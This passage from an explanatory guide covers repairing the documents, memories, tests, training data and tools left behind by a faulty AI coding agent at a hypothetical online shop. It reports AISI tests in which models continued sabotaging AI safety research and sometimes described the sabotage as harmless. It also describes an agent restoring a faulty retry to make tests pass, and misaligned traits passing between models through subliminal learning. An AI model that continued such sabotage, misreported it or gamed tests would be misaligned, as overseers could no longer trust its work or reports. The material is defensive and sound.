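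A message can't be unsent once someone has read it. The sender can only follow it with a correction, as Anthropic did when it told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. Microsoft advises identifying such points of no return in advance and putting them after all the important checks. For instance, the shop could hold its agent's outgoing emails for an hour to give someone a chance to stop a bad batch.

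If a password or access key leaks, the company can replace it so that the leaked one no longer works. It can't take back data that somebody has already read using the old one, and it can't replace leaked personal details such as customers' dates of birth. In the European Union, the company normally has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a leak of personal data. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must tell them too.

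A notice is much more useful if the company knows whom to send it to. Suppose the retry function was live for three weeks, and 300 of the 18,900 customers who ordered in that time paid twice. With the card processor's records, the shop can write to those 300 and include the refund. Without the records, it would have to write to all 18,900, needlessly alarming 18,600 people, or wait for customers to notice the second charge on their statements.

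## Correcting the documents, instructions and tools that later work relies on

After a company repairs its code, servers and customer records, its agents still read documents and run tools that the withdrawn model wrote. A false statement in any of these can lead a sound model to write faulty code.

Suppose the online shop's faulty agent also wrote a design document for the payment system, with the sentence "The card processor ignores repeated charges for the same order." In fact the processor ignores a repeat only if the request carries an idempotency key. A week later an engineer asks the agent to add a summary of the design documents to the repository's context file, and the agent shortens the sentence to "Payment calls are safe to repeat." After the shop rolls back the model, the restored model reads the context file and builds a gift card feature that tries every failed charge three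 times.

The gift card commit's provenance record accurately identifies the restored model and a date after the rollback, so a search for the faulty configuration's work won't return the commit. A search for code that depends on `retry` won't return it either, because the restored model wrote its own loop. Only the sentence in the context file connects the new fault to the old one.

As with `retry`, the shop can use its transcripts to list the sessions that read the false line. Every session in the repository reads the context file, so the shop should narrow the list to sessions that also changed payment code. If 1,000 sessions read the line and 40 of them changed payment code, engineers have 40 to review.

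The shop should correct the context file first, because agents read it every time, and then the design document. If the document stays as it is, the next agent to update the context file from it may put the line back. Replacing the line is better than deleting it, because agents will find blind retries in the payment code until engineers have repaired all of it, and may copy them. The file therefore needs an instruction such as "Never repeat a payment without an idempotency key."

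### Documents and wiki pages

Page histories show which wiki pages the agent's account edited during the exposure window. If agents worked under engineers' accounts, a language model can suggest which pages to check first, but reviewers shouldn't treat its answer as proof of who wrote a page. The high success rates in Desai and colleagues' tests were for texts written entirely by AI or entirely by a person, whereas wiki pages are often short, technical and edited by several people.

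Programs can check some of the statements on those pages. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, extracted 41,090 mentions of folders and files from the context files of 3,346 software projects and found that about 5% pointed to something missing from the project. They checked a sample of these by hand, and only 42% were real errors. Many of the others were examples or paths outside the repository. They estimated the true error rate at 2.2%, similar to the 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files that people read. A company could run the same check on everything its agent wrote, but should expect more than half of the mentions it flags not to be errors.

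Wrong paths are rarely the worst errors, because an agent that looks for a missing folder soon discovers the mistake. The sentence about repeated charges is more dangerous because nothing in the repository contradicts it. To check it, someone has to read the card processor's documentation or send the processor two test charges. With hundreds of pages to check, engineers could start with statements about money, security, deletion and outside systems.

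Correcting a wiki page may not correct every copy of it. Support staff may have pasted the old text into their saved replies. If AI agents search the wiki through a separate index, they may keep receiving the old text until someone rebuilds the index.

### Context files

Developers change context files often but remove little from them, so a false line can survive many edits to the text around it. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files. Between 59% and 67%, depending on the coding tool, had changed in more than one commit, and the typical gap between changes was one to three days. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. The researchers also labelled the changes in a sample of 100 later commits. Of those commits, 66 added instructions, and only 19 of the 139 labels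 were for deletions.

Ghimire and Damian found that 38% of the files had never changed since they were created. When a folder moved and left a statement out of date, developers usually fixed the statement in the commit that moved the folder or not at all. They had still not fixed 39% of the outdated statements, which had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

Agents write some of these files themselves. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 25% of the files had a visible agent trace on their first commit, and the true share written by agents is probably higher.

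How much the files affect agents' work is less clear. Ghimire and Damian summarize several experiments with mixed results. In one, context files reduced agents' running time and output. Others found that the files raised costs and did little or nothing to increase the number of tasks agents completed. Agents followed explicit instructions well, though less closely as a session went on, but general descriptions of a repository didn't help them. A wrong instruction, such as the shop's line about using `retry` for every outside call, will therefore probably do more harm than a wrong description.

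Context files are short enough for people to read in full. *Agent READMEs* reports median lengths from about 340 to 540 words. A company with 200 repositories might have 100,000 words of instructions, which one engineer could read in about eight hours. The engineer can use `git blame` to find lines from the exposure window, but should also read newer lines, because a faulty line that somebody later reworded will carry the later date. Some agents also read a personal instruction file on each engineer's machine, which a search of the repositories would miss.

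A rule can conflict with the code and still be correct, because it may describe what the team wants the code to become. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, usually because the code was older than the rule. One project's file told agents not to import a certain interface library because the team was removing it, but the code still imported it 132 times. If a faulty agent wrote such a rule, the reviewer has to ask the engineer who ran the session whether anyone wanted it. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which would make invented rules easier to spot.

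### Memory files, prompts and skills

Some agents save notes for their own later use, on an engineer's machine or on the vendor's servers. These memory files usually have no version history. An agent may also merge notes, so a note dated after the rollback can contain a claim from before it.

For most projects, the simplest remedy is to save a copy of the agent's memory for the investigation and then delete everything written to it since the start of the exposure window. Before the deletion, someone should look through the notes for anything people told the agent, such as which customer needs invoices in French, because it can't work that out again the way it can work out how to run the tests. Deleting these notes does much less harm than deleting the same amount of documentation, which people also use.

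A reusable prompt is a saved instruction that engineers run repeatedly. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Both tend to get copied, so a company should search for their text in every repository and on shared drives.

Reading a long skill may not reveal how it affects an agent's work. An engineer can test it by giving the restored model the same ten tasks with and without the skill. For the shop, these might be ten small payment features. If the model's code repeats charges in six of them with the skill and in none without it, the skill is probably the cause. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a difference of one task would be weak evidence. The engineer can test a doubtful line in a context file the same way.

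### Handing unfinished work to another model

A rollback can also leave tasks half done. If an engineer resumes an old session, the harness gives the restored model the faulty model's reasoning and actions as if they were its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied an extreme version of this. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, testers had one model generate realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage safety research at an AI company. They cut the records off at various points, gave them to other models as the history of the task, and checked whether each model reported and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

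When given a compromised history, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. In separate tests without a compromised history, none of the four models started any sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued and the history contained reasoning about sabotage, it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

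These figures measure how often models actively continued sabotage. A model that doesn't continue it may still leave it in place, so a 3% continuation rate doesn't mean that the model repaired the sabotage in the other 97% of cases. AISI also found that, when asked, all four models could distinguish its scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would have.

An ordinary fault may be harder to notice than the sabotage in these tests, because the history contains no sign of bad intent. The history given to the shop's restored model would show only that "it" had decided payments were safe to repeat. The shop should first correct the context file, which new sessions will also read, then close every session that the faulty configuration started and begin again from the original request. The shop will lose some finished work, but the new session won't inherit the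 old one's assumptions.

### Tests written by the suspect model

Engineers normally judge a repair by running the program's tests. If the suspect model wrote those tests, a pass may mean very little.

Many tests use a mock, a stand-in for something that is slow or expensive to use, such as a card processor. Here is a test that the shop's agent might have written for `retry`:

```python
def test_retry_after_timeout():
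    bank = Mock()
    bank.charge.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), "approved"]
    assert retry(lambda: bank.charge(40)) == "approved"
```

The mock bank fails to reply to the first charge and approves the second, so the test passes. A real bank might have taken $40 before the connection failed, and the customer would then have paid $80. The test can't detect this, because the agent built its false assumption about banks into the mock.

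The test can also interfere with a repair. If an engineer limits `retry` to one attempt as a quick fix for the double charges, the test fails. An agent told to make every test pass might then restore the second attempt.

Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this gap comes from differences between projects. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median rates were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, and in those with 10 to 49 the difference was negligible. They counted mocks and did not measure how many bugs the tests missed. Mocks are also a normal part of testing, so containing one doesn't by itself make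 a test bad.

Passing tests is stronger evidence that a repair is correct when a wrong repair is more likely to fail them. Suppose one repair in five is wrong and every correct repair passes. If independent tests catch 90% of wrong repairs, a pass reduces the chance that the repair is wrong from 20% to 2.4%. If the suspect model's tests share its mistake and catch only 20% of wrong repairs, a pass reduces that chance only to 16.7%.

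An engineer can check a test by running it on the original faulty code, where it should fail. The shop's test passes there, so it provides no evidence that the fault is gone. A better test would use the card processor's test system, cut the connection after a charge, and count the charges that went through. An engineer, or a model from another developer, could write it from the processor's documentation without looking at the old tests.

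### Training data

Companies that train models also have to deal with training data, which can pass a faulty model's errors to later models. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, and many smaller firms fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own code or transcripts. The next version could learn from the withdrawn model's output, even if the restored version finished training too early to have done so.

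Removing visibly bad examples may not be enough. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student of a neutral teacher, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

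The likely reason is that a change to a model's weights affects many outputs at once. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training to reduce that squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction depends on

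$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the examples are about, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can also move toward the teacher's preference for owls. The argument applies only to small steps from shared starting weights. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* quotes Cloud as saying that the effect occurs only when both models come from the same base model, which limits how often developers need to worry about it.

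In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for an animal rewrote ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the rewritten text raised its preference for the same animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a person checking that text for signs of the preference would have found the opposite.

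*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more fragile effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with and in 13% with no prompt, not far above the usual 9%.

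Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when training all the weights, and also between different models. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
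| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with only 160 million weights, and the other two are also for small models. In these tests, the effect was much stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model, but a shared base wasn't necessary. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text, sharing a base model didn't consistently strengthen the effect. Developers now often train models this way, so switching to a student with a different base model isn't a complete safeguard.

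The sensible policy for a developer with a faulty model is to keep that model's output out of its successors' training data, since filtering can't be trusted to remove the trait. To do this, the developer needs records of where its training data came from. The policy should cover faults in the system prompt as well as in the weights, because the owl-loving teacher model was an ordinary GPT-4.1 with an unusual prompt.

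These results give companies no reason to delete working code. Subliminal learning happens when training changes a model's weights, and an agent that reads a file during a task isn't training on it. The restored model can still copy a bad habit from the file, but a reviewer can find that habit in the text. Most of the traits in these experiments were very simple, and the students trained on little besides the teacher's output. A faulty model's commits would make up a tiny part of a large training set, which would probably weaken the effect.

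### Tools that put a fault back

A flaw can survive in a tool after every trace of it has been removed from the tool's source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to make this happen with a compiler, the program that translates source code into an executable that a computer can run.

Thompson changed a compiler so that when it compiled the login program, it added a secret password to the executable. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and restored the clean source. From then on, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source got a compiler that still had both changes. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports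 that Thompson used the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

Wheeler's remedy needs a second compiler, *T*, from an independent source. *T* compiles *s*, the source code of the suspect compiler *A*, to produce a new compiler, *B*. *B* then compiles *s* to produce *C*.

*A* and *B* contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is a faithful build of *s*, both carry out the translation *s* describes, so they should produce the same executable from the same source. If *A* also reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*, *C* should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, *C* will differ from *A* because *B* won't have them. *T* may be faulty or even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the result.

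In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) gave a formal proof that the method works and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. A match between the recompiled executable and the original shows that the original corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to check that the source code is good.

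A faulty agent can leave a similar problem without intending to. Suppose the shop's agent wrote a script that generates the code for calling each outside service, and the script puts a blind retry into every file. Engineers repair the files by hand. A month later someone adds a new delivery company and runs the script, which overwrites all the repairs.

Engineers should start with the tools that produce or check other work, such as code generators, deployment scripts and the saved prompts that an AI reviewer uses. They should rebuild and check these tools with something the suspect model didn't write. If a version from before the exposure window exists, they can restore it. Otherwise, an engineer or a model from another developer can write a replacement from a trusted description of what the tool should do, without seeing the old one. Running both versions on the same inputs will then show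 where they differ. Engineers should regenerate the files that the old tools produced only after they have replaced and checked those tools.

The shop's case differs from the compiler's in several ways, some of which help the shop. The shop's script is readable, so an engineer who knows about blind retries can find the loop and delete it. Thompson also designed his flaw to survive, whereas an agent's false statement lasts only as long as people and agents keep copying or believing it.

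Other differences make the shop's job harder. Wheeler could require an exact match because a compiler can produce the same output every time. Two models that write a script from the same description will produce different programs, so engineers can only compare how the scripts behave on the inputs they think to try. If the scripts produce files, engineers can at least compare those exactly.

An independent check is also harder to get with models than with compilers. A second compiler is very unlikely to contain Thompson's changes by accident, but models from different developers can share blind spots, as the code-review tests suggested. Two models may both assume that a timeout means the payment failed, because that mistake is common in the human code they learned from. For a tool that handles money, the person who checks the replacement should work from the card processor's documentation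 and count the charges actually recorded in the processor's test system.
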